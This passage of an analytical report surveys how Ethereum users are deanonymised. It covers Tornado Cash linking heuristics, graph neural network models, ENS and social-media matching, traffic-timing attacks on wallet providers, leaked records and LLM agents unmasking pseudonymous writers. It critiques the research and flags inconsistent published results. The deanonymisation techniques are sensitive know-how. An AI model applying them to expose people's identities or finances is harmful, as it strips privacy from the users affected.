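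1. The owner's software picks two random numbers, a secret $s$ and a nullifier $n$, and computes a commitment $C = \mathrm{Hash}(s \,\|\, n)$.
2. The owner sends 1 ether and $C$ to the pool's contract, which adds $C$ to its public list of commitments. Nobody can feasibly work back from $C$ to the two numbers.
3. Hours or months later, the software creates a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing why. Here the statement is that the user knows two numbers whose commitment is on the list.
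4. The contract receives the proof, the new address, the fee and $\mathrm{Hash}(n)$. If the proof is valid and nobody has used this hash before, the contract pays out 1 ether.

The contract stores the commitments in a Merkle tree, a structure that condenses a long list into a single hash, the root $R$. The user proves knowledge of $s$, $n$ and a path through the tree such that

$$\mathrm{Hash}(s \,\|\, n) \text{ is a leaf under } R \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{Hash}(n) = h,$$

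where only $R$ and $h$ are public. A second attempt to withdraw the same deposit would produce the same $h$, and the contract would reject it. An observer can't connect $h$ to $C$, because $C$ also depends on the secret $s$.

The new address has no ether for the network fee, so the owner uses a relayer, which submits the withdrawal and pays the fee. In an example from *Clustering Deposit and Withdrawal Activity in Tornado Cash* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025), the relayer keeps 0.02 ether of a 1-ether withdrawal and the new address gets 0.98. The relayer learns no more about the original deposit than the public ledger shows.

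A mixer's cryptography hides only which deposit belongs to which withdrawal. Anyone can still see the depositing address, the receiving address, the pool, the relayer, the fees and the time of each transaction. They can also see how the money reached the depositing address and where it goes after the receiving address.

A withdrawal's anonymity set consists of the deposits that could have funded it. Béres and colleagues reason that if a pool has had 500 deposits and 100 withdrawals, at least 400 deposits remain possible sources. In August 2022, Tornado Cash advertised an anonymity set of 51,286 for its 1-ether pool, which was the total number of deposits, without subtracting withdrawals. Wu and colleagues' Tutela tool calculates a smaller figure by excluding deposits that users have exposed through their own behaviour.

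### Three mistakes that link the two sides

Béres and colleagues looked for three kinds of user mistake in Tornado Cash withdrawals up to April 2020, about four months after the mixer launched. The first was depositing and withdrawing with the same address, which completely reveals the link between the two. Users did this in 95 of the 1,272 withdrawals from the 0.1-ether pool.

Matching unusual gas prices linked 80 withdrawals to deposits, including some that the other rules also linked. Wallets normally set the gas price to a whole number of gwei, or billionths of an ether. One depositor set a price of 5.130909091 gwei, and a withdrawal at the same price followed 140 blocks, or about half an hour, later. The rule can work only when users submit their own withdrawals, because a relayer chooses its own gas price.

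The third mistake was sending money directly between a depositing and a withdrawing address, which linked 113 withdrawals. Béres and colleagues suspect that people think of the new address as clean and don't realise that a payment from an old one undoes the mixing.

Together, the three rules linked 17.1% of withdrawals from the 0.1-ether pool and 5.3% (7 of 132) from the 100-ether pool.

Linking a deposit to a withdrawal also slightly reduces other users' anonymity, because it removes the deposit from their anonymity sets. If 17.1% of deposits are removed this way, each remaining user loses about 0.27 bits of anonymity, while a user whose mistake revealed a link loses all of it, which is 8.6 bits in a set of 400.

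Timing can be more damaging to privacy. Most of the linked users had left their money in the 0.1-ether pool for less than a day. Béres and colleagues report that assuming each withdrawal was deposited within the previous day cuts the average anonymity set in that pool from 400 to almost 12, which gives an observer about 5 bits of information.

However, this average leaves out the withdrawals where the assumption was wrong. The authors estimate that counting them would add 63 places to the average rank of the correct deposit, which would put it around 70th. Random guessing among 400 deposits would put it around 200th, so the rule still helps, but far less than the average of 12 suggests. The test also used only pairs found by the fee and direct-transfer rules, and people who make the mistakes those rules detect may withdraw sooner than others.

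Repeated withdrawals to one address are another clue. In the same pool, 83 addresses had received two withdrawals and 27 had received three. If someone makes three deposits of 10 ether and seven of 1 ether, then withdraws the same combination to one address, few other users could match that pattern. *Tracing Money Laundering Across DeFi, Bridges, and Mixers on Ethereum* (2026) includes a rule of this kind but treats the matches only as candidates for further investigation.

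### Later counts on three blockchains

Cristodaro and colleagues extended the measurements to August 2024 and added the Tornado Cash pools on BNB Smart Chain and Polygon. They kept the same-address rule and widened the direct-transfer rule to include two popular tokens. They dropped the fee rule and added a first-in-first-out rule, which matches each remaining deposit with the earliest withdrawal that follows it.

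The table shows the share of all withdrawals from each Ethereum pool that the rules linked. The last three columns use the counts by Cristodaro and colleagues.

| Pool | All three 2020 rules | Same address, to 2024 | Direct transfer, to 2024 | First in, first out, to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 ether | 17.1% | 9.6% | 12.0% | 40.7% |
| 1 ether | 13.2% | 8.2% | 3.3% | 23.6% |
| 10 ether | 8.1% | 4.3% | 3.1% | 18.9% |
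| 100 ether | 5.3% | 13.0% | 2% | 9.1% |

In the 2020 figures, people with more at stake seemed more careful, but the later figures don't support this. Users of the 100-ether pool now reuse addresses more often than users of the other pools. Some of them may not have wanted anonymity, since Tornado Cash once paid rewards for using its pools.

Across all the Ethereum pools, the same-address and direct-transfer rules link 12.6% of withdrawals. Rates calculated from the published counts are about 14% for Polygon and 6% for BNB Smart Chain, although the range in the paper's abstract is 5.1% to 12.6%. Users make the same mistakes on all three networks, which suggests that the cause is their habits rather than a flaw in one blockchain.

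The first-in-first-out rule raises the Ethereum total to 34.7%, but its matches are much weaker evidence. If three people deposit at 10:00, 10:05 and 10:10, and the second withdraws at 10:20, the rule wrongly matches the withdrawal to the first person's deposit. In a busy pool, some withdrawal will follow almost any deposit, whether or not the same person made both.

Cristodaro and colleagues also say in their abstract that statistical tests rule out chance for these matches, but the test they describe covers only direct transfers. They counted how often randomly chosen addresses had paid each other. They call the first-in-first-out rule speculative, but include its matches in their total of \$2.3 billion in linked withdrawals. Address reuse on Ethereum alone accounts for more than \$1.1 billion of that total.

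### MixBroker: predicting missing links

The rules don't cover users who avoid these mistakes, but a GNN might still detect that their depositing and withdrawing accounts behave alike. *Breaking the Anonymity of Ethereum Mixing Services Using Graph Feature Learning* (Du, Che and colleagues, 2024) introduces MixBroker for this purpose. It treats the problem as link prediction, in which a model learns from known edges to estimate the probability of a missing one.

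In MixBroker's graph, the nodes are accounts that have used Tornado Cash. *HiLoMix* (Tu, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes the edges as known associations between accounts with the same owner. Few such associations are known. When Tu and colleagues built a graph of this kind from newer data, the average account had 0.06 edges, so at least 94% of accounts had none. For accounts without edges, a GNN has no neighbours to learn from and must rely on each account's own features.

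Du and colleagues created their known pairs using the Ethereum Name Service. According to Che, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Correlating Account on Ethereum Mixing Service via Domain-Invariant feature learning*, the data set has 103 pairs with 46 features, including times, amounts and gas prices. Che and colleagues made another 103 false pairs by shuffling the addresses. Telling true pairs from shuffled ones is much easier than searching a whole pool.

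Three later papers re-ran MixBroker as a baseline and got very different results. Che and colleagues, whose team overlaps with MixBroker's, measured an F1 score of 0.85, and Tu and colleagues measured 0.79. Miao and colleagues measured 0.47 on one data set and 0.62 on another.

Miao and colleagues also measured the AUC, the probability that a model gives a random true pair a higher score than a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and MixBroker reached 0.56 and 0.51. The teams used different known pairs and features, so a score from one of these papers is weak evidence of how the same model would perform elsewhere.

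### StealthLink: borrowing from Bitcoin

Che and colleagues addressed the shortage of known pairs by first training their model, StealthLink, on a different problem. They used 54,504 Bitcoin addresses labelled with categories such as "gambling" or "money laundering", which they merged into two classes, malicious and benign. StealthLink then applies what it learned to Tornado Cash.

For each pair of addresses, StealthLink uses a GNN to turn the transaction subgraph around each address into a vector, then concatenates the two vectors. Another network, the feature generator, trains against two classifiers to produce features that work for both the Bitcoin data and the mixer pairs. Training first makes the classifiers' predictions for the mixer pairs differ as much as possible, then adjusts the generator so that the predictions match. Finally, StealthLink freezes the generator and trains a new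 classifier on a few known pairs.

The 291 known pairs came from Béres and colleagues and from Du and colleagues. StealthLink's F1 score was 0.81 after training on one labelled example, 0.96 after three and 0.97 after ten. Without the Bitcoin data, its score after three examples was only 0.64.

It is unclear why the Bitcoin data should help this much. The Bitcoin labels record whether a single address is malicious, not whether two addresses have the same owner. Che and colleagues argue that the two data sets have similar statistical distributions, but that doesn't make the tasks similar, and they compared 46 mixer features with 46 combinations of Bitcoin features that measure different things.

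The test with unequal numbers of true and false pairs raises a more serious doubt. With 25 false pairs for each true one, the reported F1 score is 0.81, with a standard deviation of 0.0678. These figures, and the matching precision and recall, are identical to those for training on a single example. With 5, 10 and 15 false pairs per true one, the standard deviations are identical to those for training on ten, five and three examples, respectively. All twelve standard deviations match to four decimal places. Separate experiments wouldn't produce this pattern, so parts of one table were probably reused in the other. StealthLink's results on unbalanced data are unusable until the team explains the duplication.

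Those results would matter most to an investigator. Che and colleagues collected 30,823 depositing and 44,814 withdrawing addresses, which can form about 1.4 billion pairs, nearly all of them false matches.

A fixed rule that matches unusual gas prices found 13% of the known pairs, and 93% of its matches were correct. Another rule, which compares deposits and withdrawals across several pools, found 7% and made no false matches. Rules of this kind seem to miss most pairs but rarely make false matches, at least on these data.

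### HiLoMix: what sets an account apart

Tu and colleagues added transactions to the empty graph. HiLoMix's graph has 106,982 accounts, 371,181 edges between accounts and Tornado Cash contracts, and 4,074 edges between accounts with a presumed common owner. Each account has 197 features describing how often and when it used the mixer, and at what gas prices.

The additional edges connect nearly every account, but mostly to the same few contracts. An ordinary graph convolution would then mix similar information into everyone's features. HiLoMix has two networks that treat neighbours in opposite ways:

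$$H_l = (I + \tilde{A}_{\text{low}})\,H_{l-1} \qquad\text{and}\qquad H_l = (I - \alpha \tilde{A}_{\text{high}})\,H_{l-1}.$$

The first network adds the neighbours' features to the account's own, and the second subtracts a part of them, set by $\alpha$. A small network sets each edge's weight in $\tilde{A}_{\text{low}}$ and $\tilde{A}_{\text{high}}$. Suppose an account has a value of 5, its neighbours contribute 4 in both networks, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The first network gives 9 and the second gives 3. The second network preserves differences between an account and its neighbours that the first one blurs.

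Training also accounts for the possibility that some labels are wrong. A label that both networks find easy to predict gets full weight. If both networks confidently contradict a label, the program reverses it and weights it by their confidence. All other labels get half weight.

HiLoMix reached an F1 score of 0.84 and an AUC of 0.91. In a separate test, it ranked the right partner against 50 false ones. The usual measure for this is the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average of scores of 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third, and so on. HiLoMix had an MRR of 0.46 and put the right partner in the top ten 80% of the time. Guessing would give an MRR of 0.09 and a top-ten rate of 20%. MixBroker did only slightly better than guessing, with 0.11 and 33%. BERT4ETH, the sequence model that Hu and colleagues had tested on ENS pairs, reached 0.34 and 57%, more than any of the standard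 GNNs.

A realistic search would involve far more than 51 candidates. When the true partner ranks third, two of the 50 false partners, or 4%, have scored higher. If the same share held among 50,000 candidates, about 2,000 would rank above the true partner.

HiLoMix combines the predictions of two GNNs and three conventional models, and the GNNs contributed less to its performance. Removing them lowered the F1 score from 0.84 to 0.81 and the MRR from 0.46 to 0.35, while removing the conventional models lowered the scores to 0.74 and 0.30. Much of the information evidently comes from the 197 account features, as it did in many tests of account-type classification.

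### GradWATCH: the order of events

GradWATCH, which Miao and colleagues describe in *Tracing Your Account*, adds temporal information. The team first removed relayers and other intermediaries so that each remaining transaction connects a user directly with a pool. This reduced 526,472 transaction records to 150,315. The graph has 107,000 nodes and, like HiLoMix's, contains both transactions and presumed associations.

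The program divides this graph into time slices and moves a window across them. Inside the window, it tests the model's current settings on the next slice, works out how they should change, and combines these corrections into one update. This favours settings that still work on slightly later data. In the main test, the AUC was 0.97 with 100 slices and a window of 15. It fell to 0.73 with a window of one slice.

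Miao and colleagues evaluated GradWATCH on two sets of known pairs. The larger has 16,805 pairs that they inferred from gas prices and the timing of deposits and withdrawals. The smaller has 140 pairs from ENS records. On the larger set, GradWATCH had an F1 score of 0.90 and an MRR of 0.91. On the ENS pairs, the AUC fell to 0.84, the F1 score to 0.68 and the MRR to 0.54. The smaller set also provides much less training data, so the different labels may not explain the whole decline.

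Some of the published error rates for GradWATCH contradict each other. The paper reports that the model found 85% of the true pairs in the larger set and missed 8%, but these shares must add up to 100%. It also reports a false-positive rate of 17%, whereas the model's precision and recall imply a rate of only 4.6% if the test used equal numbers of true and false pairs, as the figures for several rival models suggest. Even at 4.6%, comparing one account with all the others in the graph would return about 4,900 false matches.

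| Model | Graph | Known pairs | False pairs in the test | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixBroker, by Du and colleagues | Accounts and known associations | 103 | Shuffled true pairs, as used by Che and colleagues | F1 of 0.47 to 0.85 in later re-runs |
| StealthLink, by Che and colleagues | Subgraph around each address | 291 | Up to 25 per true pair, but those results are unreliable | F1 of 0.97 after ten examples |
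| HiLoMix, by Tu and colleagues | Accounts, mixer contracts and associations | 4,074 | 50 per true pair when ranking | F1 of 0.84, MRR of 0.46 |
| GradWATCH, by Miao and colleagues | Similar to HiLoMix, in time slices | 16,805 from transactions, 140 from ENS | Apparently one per true pair | AUC of 0.97 and 0.84 |

### Known pairs that come from users' mistakes

Only Tornado Cash's users know which deposits and withdrawals belong together, and the contract does not record the links. Researchers therefore use the behavioural rules to find most of the pairs they treat as known. Some of these pairs are wrong, and the correct ones come mostly from careless users.

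The teams have focused mostly on pairs that are falsely linked. Che and colleagues point out that a direct payment may be an airdrop from a stranger, so it doesn't prove that two accounts share an owner. When they deliberately added false pairs to StealthLink's training data, its F1 score fell from 0.95 with 5% false pairs to 0.76 with 50%. But random false pairs are easier for a model to ignore than a rule's mistakes, which follow a pattern. If a rule links every airdrop sender to every recipient, a model can learn to treat airdrops as evidence of shared ownership.

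HiLoMix's weighting of labels has a similar limit. Tu and colleagues measured its benefit on pairs identified by the same rules, so a model that correctly rejected a false pair would be marked wrong. They also acknowledge that the rules capture mainly careless users and often miss criminals who try to avoid detection, and giving doubtful labels less weight doesn't add examples of the users the rules miss.

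The models may also just learn the rules that produced their labels. Some of the labels for HiLoMix and GradWATCH came from matching gas prices, and HiLoMix's features include gas-price statistics. GradWATCH's input includes transaction times, which also helped produce its labels. A fairer test would remove these clues from the input, as Béres and colleagues did with direct payments. An even better test would train the models on pairs found by one rule and test them on pairs found by another. Neither HiLoMix nor GradWATCH has undergone such a test.

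ENS pairs avoid part of this circularity, which makes GradWATCH's weaker result the more informative of its two. But Miao and colleagues assume common ownership when one account transfers an ENS name to another or creates a subdomain for it. This assumption can be wrong, because people can also sell names to strangers and organisations can give subdomains to their members. The pairs also cover only users who were careless enough to leave a public ENS record linking a depositing address to a withdrawing one.

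### Thieves who keep the two sides apart

The best evidence on careful users comes from thefts in which outside investigators had already identified both deposits and withdrawals. In *How Attackers Launder Funds through Mixers*, Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) collected 27 such cases from 2020 to 2025, in which thieves put about \$1.1 billion into Tornado Cash and Railgun. The data set contains 5,349 deposits and 3,951 withdrawals.

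The simple rules matched very few of the thieves' addresses. Only 1.48% of the addresses both deposited and withdrew, 1.27% took part in a direct payment between a depositing and a withdrawing address, and 0.64% made a deposit and also initiated a withdrawal transaction. The rule that worked in the most cases found a match in only 4 of the 27.

Timing didn't help much either. In 25 cases, the thieves began withdrawing before they had finished depositing, so the order of transactions didn't show which withdrawal belonged to which deposit. First-in-first-out matching would produce many matches in these cases, but there would be no reason to trust them.

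These habits also deprive a GNN of useful data. Before first using a mixer, 98.6% of the withdrawing addresses had been active for at most a day. A model can't compare the daily activity or most-used services of an account that has no history. If hundreds of new addresses have each received one withdrawal through a relayer, they occupy nearly the same position in the graph. Bingham's proof for hidden company owners then largely applies, and only details such as the time, the relayer or later spending can identify the right address.

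On average, 68% of a thief's withdrawing addresses later sent money to a recipient that another of the thief's withdrawing addresses also paid. Among depositing addresses, 90% shared a source of funds with another depositing address. These overlaps link withdrawals to each other and deposits to each other, but they don't link deposits to withdrawals.

Fu and colleagues built MixGuard, which looks for transactions that belong to the same theft without matching individual deposits and withdrawals. It combines a two-layer GNN with separate networks for each address's behaviour and for the path of the money. The program first groups very similar transactions, then links groups that probably belong to the same theft.

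The team tested MixGuard only on thefts that were not in its training data. On average, 96% of its alerts were correct, and the ten best groups for each theft covered 96% of that theft's transactions. However, nearly a third of the transactions in the full data set came from thefts, a much higher share than an investigator should expect. On new data from January 2026, MixGuard flagged 80 transactions, of which 55 belonged to four publicly reported incidents. The team found no clear sign of laundering in the other 25.

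A group found by MixGuard doesn't necessarily link deposits to withdrawals. In three published examples, one group contained only deposits (140), another contained only withdrawals (228), and the third, from Railgun, contained both. The results still show that careful use of a mixer doesn't hide a large operation if the thief moves money through dozens of addresses in similar ways.

Fu and colleagues could include a theft only if investigators had traced at least one of its withdrawals, so their data omits thieves who left no usable trace. Their results also provide little evidence about people who make a single deposit, wait, and withdraw once to a new address through a relayer. No published test includes known deposit-withdrawal pairs for such people, and their transactions form no larger pattern for MixGuard to recognise.

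## How an address is tied to a named person

The ledger does not contain account owners' names. A name can come from the account's owner, from people who have paid the owner, or from companies that handle the owner's money or internet traffic. Reading a name from these sources takes no machine learning. Address linking still matters, because once one address in a group has a name, the same name can be applied to the others.

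GNNs have done poorly at identifying the person behind an address. In a test that matched Ethereum addresses to Twitter accounts, the best GNN did little more than halve the list of candidates. Researchers who watched internet traffic did far better, and could tie an Ethereum address to an internet connection in about 95% of cases after three transactions.

### What exchanges know

An exchange that checks its customers' identities has each customer's name, identity document and usually bank details. It also has a record of the deposit address it gave each customer and the destination of each withdrawal. If Lena Novak, the invented fundraiser, withdraws 2 ether to 0xd2f0…77a5, the exchange can immediately attach her name to that address. But the record proves only that she requested the payment, and the address may belong to a friend she was paying.

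Outsiders can identify some of the exchanges that hold customers' names. Stanford SNAP, a university collection of network data, includes 296 exchange addresses that Etherscan had publicly labelled by May 2020. Some belong to decentralised exchanges, which are programs and generally have no customer files. When one of the other addresses pays 0xd2f0…77a5, anyone can tell which company has the customer's name on file. The name itself is available to employees with access, to authorities with the legal power to demand it, and to anyone who steals the files.

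If an investigator has linked twenty addresses and only one of them has ever dealt with an exchange, a single request for that exchange's records can identify the owner of all twenty, provided the links are right.

### Names that owners publish

People register ENS names so that others can pay them easily, and anyone can look up the address a name points to. *Ethereum Name Service* (2021) reports 465,827 registered names, with 67% of all record settings pointing to blockchain addresses. ENS text records can also hold a website, an email address or a social media name.

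An ENS name that points to an address does not prove who holds the address, because anyone can register an unclaimed name and point it to any address, including someone else's. For example, someone other than Lena Novak could register lenanovak.eth and point it to a known phishing account. A reverse record, which leads from the address to the name, is better evidence because the address's holder must approve it, though the name may still be a pseudonym.

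People who publish their ENS names often don't seem to consider what else the names reveal. Béres and colleagues found that some of the 890 ENS names they had collected from Twitter belonged to addresses that had used gambling or adult services. Anyone who read those Twitter profiles could have found this out for free.

Some platforms let users link their Ethereum addresses to their social media accounts. Farcaster, a social network that registers its users on a blockchain, lets them attach addresses to their profiles, and *Beyond Single-Tokenomics* (2025) reports 794,386 attached addresses. OpenSea, a marketplace for digital collectibles known as NFTs, lets users show a verified Twitter account on their profiles.

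### Matching addresses to Twitter accounts

*EX-Graph* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses these OpenSea profiles to link Ethereum addresses to the follower network of Twitter, now X. The data set contains 2.6 million Ethereum addresses, with 29.6 million NFT-related transactions from March to August 2022, and 1.1 million Twitter accounts, with 3.8 million follower relationships. OpenSea's verified profiles connect 30,667 of the addresses to a Twitter account.

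The team tested whether a model could predict such connections from eight numbers describing each node's position in its network and eight summarising the text and follower counts of each matched Twitter profile. They held back a fifth of the known matches for testing and added one wrong pair for every true pair. The best of 13 methods, a GNN called DAGNN, reached an AUC of 0.74. Two random-walk methods scored 0.42, which is worse than guessing.

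An AUC of 0.74 means that a wrong account has a 26% chance of scoring higher than the right one. In a search among $N$ accounts, the right one therefore ranks on average at

$$1 + (1 - \text{AUC})(N - 1).$$

That is about 2,600th place among 10,000 candidates, compared with 5,000th for random guessing, and would be about 287,000th among all 1.1 million Twitter accounts in the data. Béres and colleagues use the same relation between AUC and rank, but their formula works only if rank 1 is the worst.

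DAGNN's AUC of 0.74 reflects an average rank, so it doesn't show how many owners can be identified. A model that ranked the right account first for 48% of owners and guessed for the rest would have the same AUC, and nearly half of the owners would lose their anonymity. DAGNN's other scores suggest that it only narrows the search slightly. Its precision of 0.66 and F1 of 0.79 imply that it accepted about 98% of the true pairs but also about half of the wrong ones. A search among 10,000 accounts would then return around 5,000 matches, which provides about one bit of information when singling out one account takes more than 13.

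The AUC also may not measure ranking. For eight of the 13 methods, including DAGNN, the AUC equals the accuracy. This would happen if the team had calculated it from the models' yes-or-no answers instead of their scores. DAGNN might then rank accounts better than 0.74 suggests, but the paper doesn't report where the right account ranked in a longer list.

The verified matches are a bigger threat to privacy than the predictions. The team got them without a model, by looking up each address through OpenSea's public interface. This works much better for ordinary collectors than for people with something to hide. About 1.2% of all addresses in the data have a verified Twitter account. At that rate, about 17 of the 1,445 addresses labelled for wash trading (trading with oneself to fake demand) would have one, but only three do.

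### Donations, wages and shared bills

A charity that publishes a donation address identifies that address as its own, and anyone can then see which addresses have sent it money, but not who owns them. A supporter who posts "just gave 0.137 ether" reveals the amount and rough time of their payment. Few other payments to that charity will match both, so the post can link the supporter to their address.

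An employer that pays wages in cryptocurrency knows which address belongs to each employee. Employees can work out some of these links themselves, because each sees which address pays their wage and can look up its other payments. If that address paid eleven people in May and twelve in June, the new recipient is probably the colleague who started in June. Her workmates can then see her salary and the other transactions at her address.

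Splitting a restaurant bill has the same effect on a smaller scale. The friend who sends the money already knows the recipient's name and learns their Ethereum address. Friends have no special access, and most users probably think about them less than any other source.

### The traffic between a wallet and its provider

Most wallets reach the Ethereum network through an access provider, which can see both the user's Ethereum address and their IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. *Is Your Wallet Snitching On You?* (2023) notes that Infura, the default provider for the popular wallet MetaMask, had announced that it would collect both, which would allow it to link them for millions of users. The study also found that 211 of 616 blockchain apps and 13 of 100 wallets passed users' Ethereum addresses to other companies.

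Encryption hides the content of these requests from everyone else on the route, but not their size or timing. In *Time Tells All*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed that size and timing can be enough to find the user's Ethereum address.

After sending a payment, a wallet repeatedly checks with its provider whether the network has confirmed it. The messages change in a recognisable way once it has. An observer who sees this change can infer that the payment is probably in one of the last three blocks, which cover about 36 seconds. In August 2024, three blocks held roughly 460 transactions, so the observer has a list of a few hundred possible senders. When the same internet connection sends another payment, the observer makes a new list and keeps only the addresses that appear on both.

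Most strangers drop out quickly. The average sender in August 2024 made five transactions that month and had about a one in 15,000 chance of appearing in any given 36-second window. Trading bots and exchanges send so often that they can appear on every list, so the team removed all addresses that averaged more than about one transaction an hour (0.03% of senders). According to their model, the chance that at least one stranger would remain on the list after three rounds was 98% without this step and 1.5% with it.

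The researchers tested the method on 90 simulated users who copied the timing of real people's transactions. After three transactions, it singled out the right address in 96.8% of cases on a test version of Ethereum and 95.33% on the real network. The real-network test involved only 100 transactions, or 33 separate groups of three, so the second figure is less precise than it looks. For very active users, the method left about 17 candidates on average. All the traffic came from the team's own devices.

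An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Deanonymizing Ethereum Users behind Third-Party RPC Services* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), needed less data. The observer sent their own transaction immediately after the user's and compared when the two reached other computers on the network. This identified the right address in 90% of cases from one transaction and in 96.6% from about two. The test on the real network used 30 transactions, and each attempt costs the observer a transaction fee.

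Both methods require a position on the route between the user and the provider, which internet companies, governments and whoever runs an office network can have. The internet company can match an IP address to the customer who pays for the connection, but a whole family or office may share that connection. An employer who watches one particular computer already knows the user's name and only needs to find the Ethereum address.

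### Leaked customer data

When a company's records leak, anyone who downloads the file can see information that was previously available to only a few employees. The damage depends on what the file contains. An exchange's list of names and withdrawal addresses is enough on its own to tie those addresses to named people. A customer list from a shop that sells wallet devices shows who probably owns cryptocurrency and where they live, but not which addresses are theirs.

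A company's leaked file that omits addresses can still reveal them if it lists exact payments. For example, it might show a withdrawal of 1.2837 ether at 14:03. The ledger gained about 770 transactions a minute in August 2024, and it's unlikely that two in the same minute were for that exact amount. Anyone with the file can then find the matching transaction on the ledger and read the address from it. Users can't undo this by closing their account with the company, because the leaked file and the transaction both remain.

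### Language models that identify pseudonymous writers

Many people use the same pseudonym on Ethereum and on internet forums. Identifying the person behind such a pseudonym used to take an investigator hours of reading. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can do this work instead.

Researchers began with 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profile. After removing names, links and other direct identifiers, they gave a summary of each person's posts to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent named the right person in 226 cases (67%) and a wrong one in 25. In the rest, it almost always gave no answer. Each search cost between one and four dollars.

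A larger test went in the opposite direction, starting from 987 LinkedIn profiles and searching for each person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. A language model summarised every account's posts, and the program picked the 100 summaries most similar to each profile. Another model chose one of these or none, and a stronger model checked the choice and rated its confidence. With the confidence threshold set so that 99% of its answers were right, the program found 45% of the accounts. Similarity alone found 4%, and an older statistical method found 0.1%.

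This is far better than the match between Ethereum and Twitter, probably because people reveal much more about themselves in writing than in a count of their transactions. The amount of text matters too. In a test that matched film fans across Reddit communities, the program found 3% of users who had mentioned only one film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more in both, with 90% of its answers correct.

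These experiments used data from Hacker News, LinkedIn, Reddit and interview transcripts, not from a blockchain. The results apply to Ethereum only when a writer has also published an address, as Farcaster users do when they attach one to their profile. Anyone who identifies the writer can then link the address to that person.

Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link to their LinkedIn page may be easier to find than people who want to stay anonymous. They argue that the rate of false matches should carry over to other users even if the success rate doesn't, but this is hard to check when almost nobody has a match. From a Reddit test, they estimate that if only one person in 10,000 had a match, their method could still find 9% of those who did, with 90% of its answers correct. This would require a wrong answer for no more than about one in a million people without a match. The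 test included 5,000 people without a match, so even if the method made no mistakes with them, its true error rate could be 600 times that limit.

### Five addresses and one public name

Suppose Lena Novak registers lenanovak.eth for 0xd2f0…77a5, and a linking program has already grouped that address with four others. The probabilities in the table are invented, and the one for the savings address assumes the link to the salary address is correct.

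| Address | Evidence | Probability | What its history shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0xd2f0…77a5 | Public ENS name | – | Purchases of digital art |
| Fundraising | Same habits and services | 90% | Donations to an animal shelter |
| Salary | Same deposit address at an exchange | 95% | Monthly income and employer |
| Savings | Payments from the salary address | 80% | Total wealth |
| Rarely used | Similar active hours | 50% | Payments to a clinic |

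Novak has published one address, but an observer can now read her income, savings and medical payments, including those from years before she registered the name. Even if she deletes the record, the ledger still contains the transaction that created it.

The group also gives observers more ways to identify her, because a name tied to any one of the five addresses identifies the owner of them all. If each address had an independent 5% chance of acquiring a name through a leak, a careless post or an exchange record, there would be a 23% chance that at least one of them did.

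However, the chance that all four links are right is $0.90 \times 0.95 \times 0.80 \times 0.50 \approx 34\%$. The file on Novak therefore probably contains somebody else's payments, and the clinic payments are the most doubtful.

### Which users are most exposed

The table ranks ordinary users' addresses from most to least exposed. The order is a judgement based on how many people can obtain the name and how much work it takes.

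| Type of address | Who can name the owner |
|---|---|
| Public ENS name, verified social media account or donation page under a real name | Anyone |
| No public name, but a strong link to an address that has one | Anyone with a linking tool, with some risk of error |
| Regular exchange use, no public name | The exchange, authorities, and anyone with leaked records |
| Regular use without an exchange | People who trade with the owner, and companies or governments that see the internet traffic |
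| Isolated and rarely used | Possibly the access provider or the person who funded it |

The ranking depends on who is looking. A curious neighbour can find a public name far more easily than an exchange record, but a government that can demand the exchange's files needs little more than paperwork to get the record. A pseudonymous ENS name belongs near the top only once somebody has identified the person behind it, which language models may now make much easier.

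People who rarely use an address are harder to identify because there is less to compare. An address that sends only one or two payments gives the passive traffic method too few lists to work with, although the 2024 method often needed only one. But if the address's first ether came straight from an exchange, the exchange can name the customer who withdrew it, however rarely the owner uses the address afterwards.

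## Who uses these tools, and what can go wrong for account holders

Companies and governments screen blockchain addresses on a large scale, mainly to find stolen money and enforce anti-money-laundering laws. After thieves took more than \$6 billion from the exchange Binance in October 2026, tracing helped freeze or recover nearly half of it. The same tools can also block innocent people's money, and a block requires only an address, not a name. Robbers and kidnappers seem to rely less on graph analysis than on leaked customer files and what victims have made public.

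### Who screens addresses, and why

Chainalysis, the best-known analytics firm, has customers in more than 70 countries, according to *AI Cops Are Now Tracking Crypto Transactions Through the Dystopian Blockchain Panopticon* (Torpey, 2026). Its competitors include TRM Labs, Elliptic and Crystal Intelligence. These firms label addresses and sell the results to organisations with different aims and powers.

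| User | Typical question | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange | Does this deposit come from a theft or a sanctioned service? | Hold the deposit or freeze the customer's account |
| Stablecoin issuer | Does this address hold stolen tokens? | Stop the address from moving its tokens |
| Police | Where did the money go, and who knows the recipient's name? | Demand customer records and seek seizure orders |
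| Tax agency | Has this taxpayer left out income or accounts? | Demand records and assess tax |

A stablecoin is a token that its issuer tries to keep at a fixed value, usually one US dollar. Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, and Tether, which issues USDT, can block any address from moving their tokens. Ether has no issuer, so nobody can block an address from moving it.

Governments are large customers. In July 2026, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) gave TRM Labs a \$94.7 million contract for software and support. Chainalysis challenged the award in court because ICE had not opened it to competition, and called it the largest blockchain analytics contract the federal government had ever awarded. ICE had earlier asked vendors whether investigators could flag an address so that exchanges would be warned automatically when its funds moved and could hold them.

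### What is known about the methods

The simplest documented method is to look up an address in a list of labels. Iknaio, which sells tracing tools, offers one that checks whether an address has tags connecting it with known child sexual abuse material. Such a tool finds only addresses that somebody has already labelled, but an investigator can check the source of each label if the vendor discloses it.

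Clustering rules extend an address's label to the other addresses in its cluster. Korolev describes ordinary screening as a mixture of official lists, clustering and vendors' labels whose origin customers can't inspect. Korolev sells an alternative, but the description fits what vendors disclose. The clustering rule Korolev describes groups addresses that pay together in one transaction, so vendors presumably use other rules on Ethereum, such as grouping addresses that send to the same deposit address.

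Learned scores are a third possibility. Korolev's screening system, a documented commercial example, uses a GNN. Its training labels come from official lists, public collections and the company's own searches, and the system records the source of each of its 301,304 label entries.

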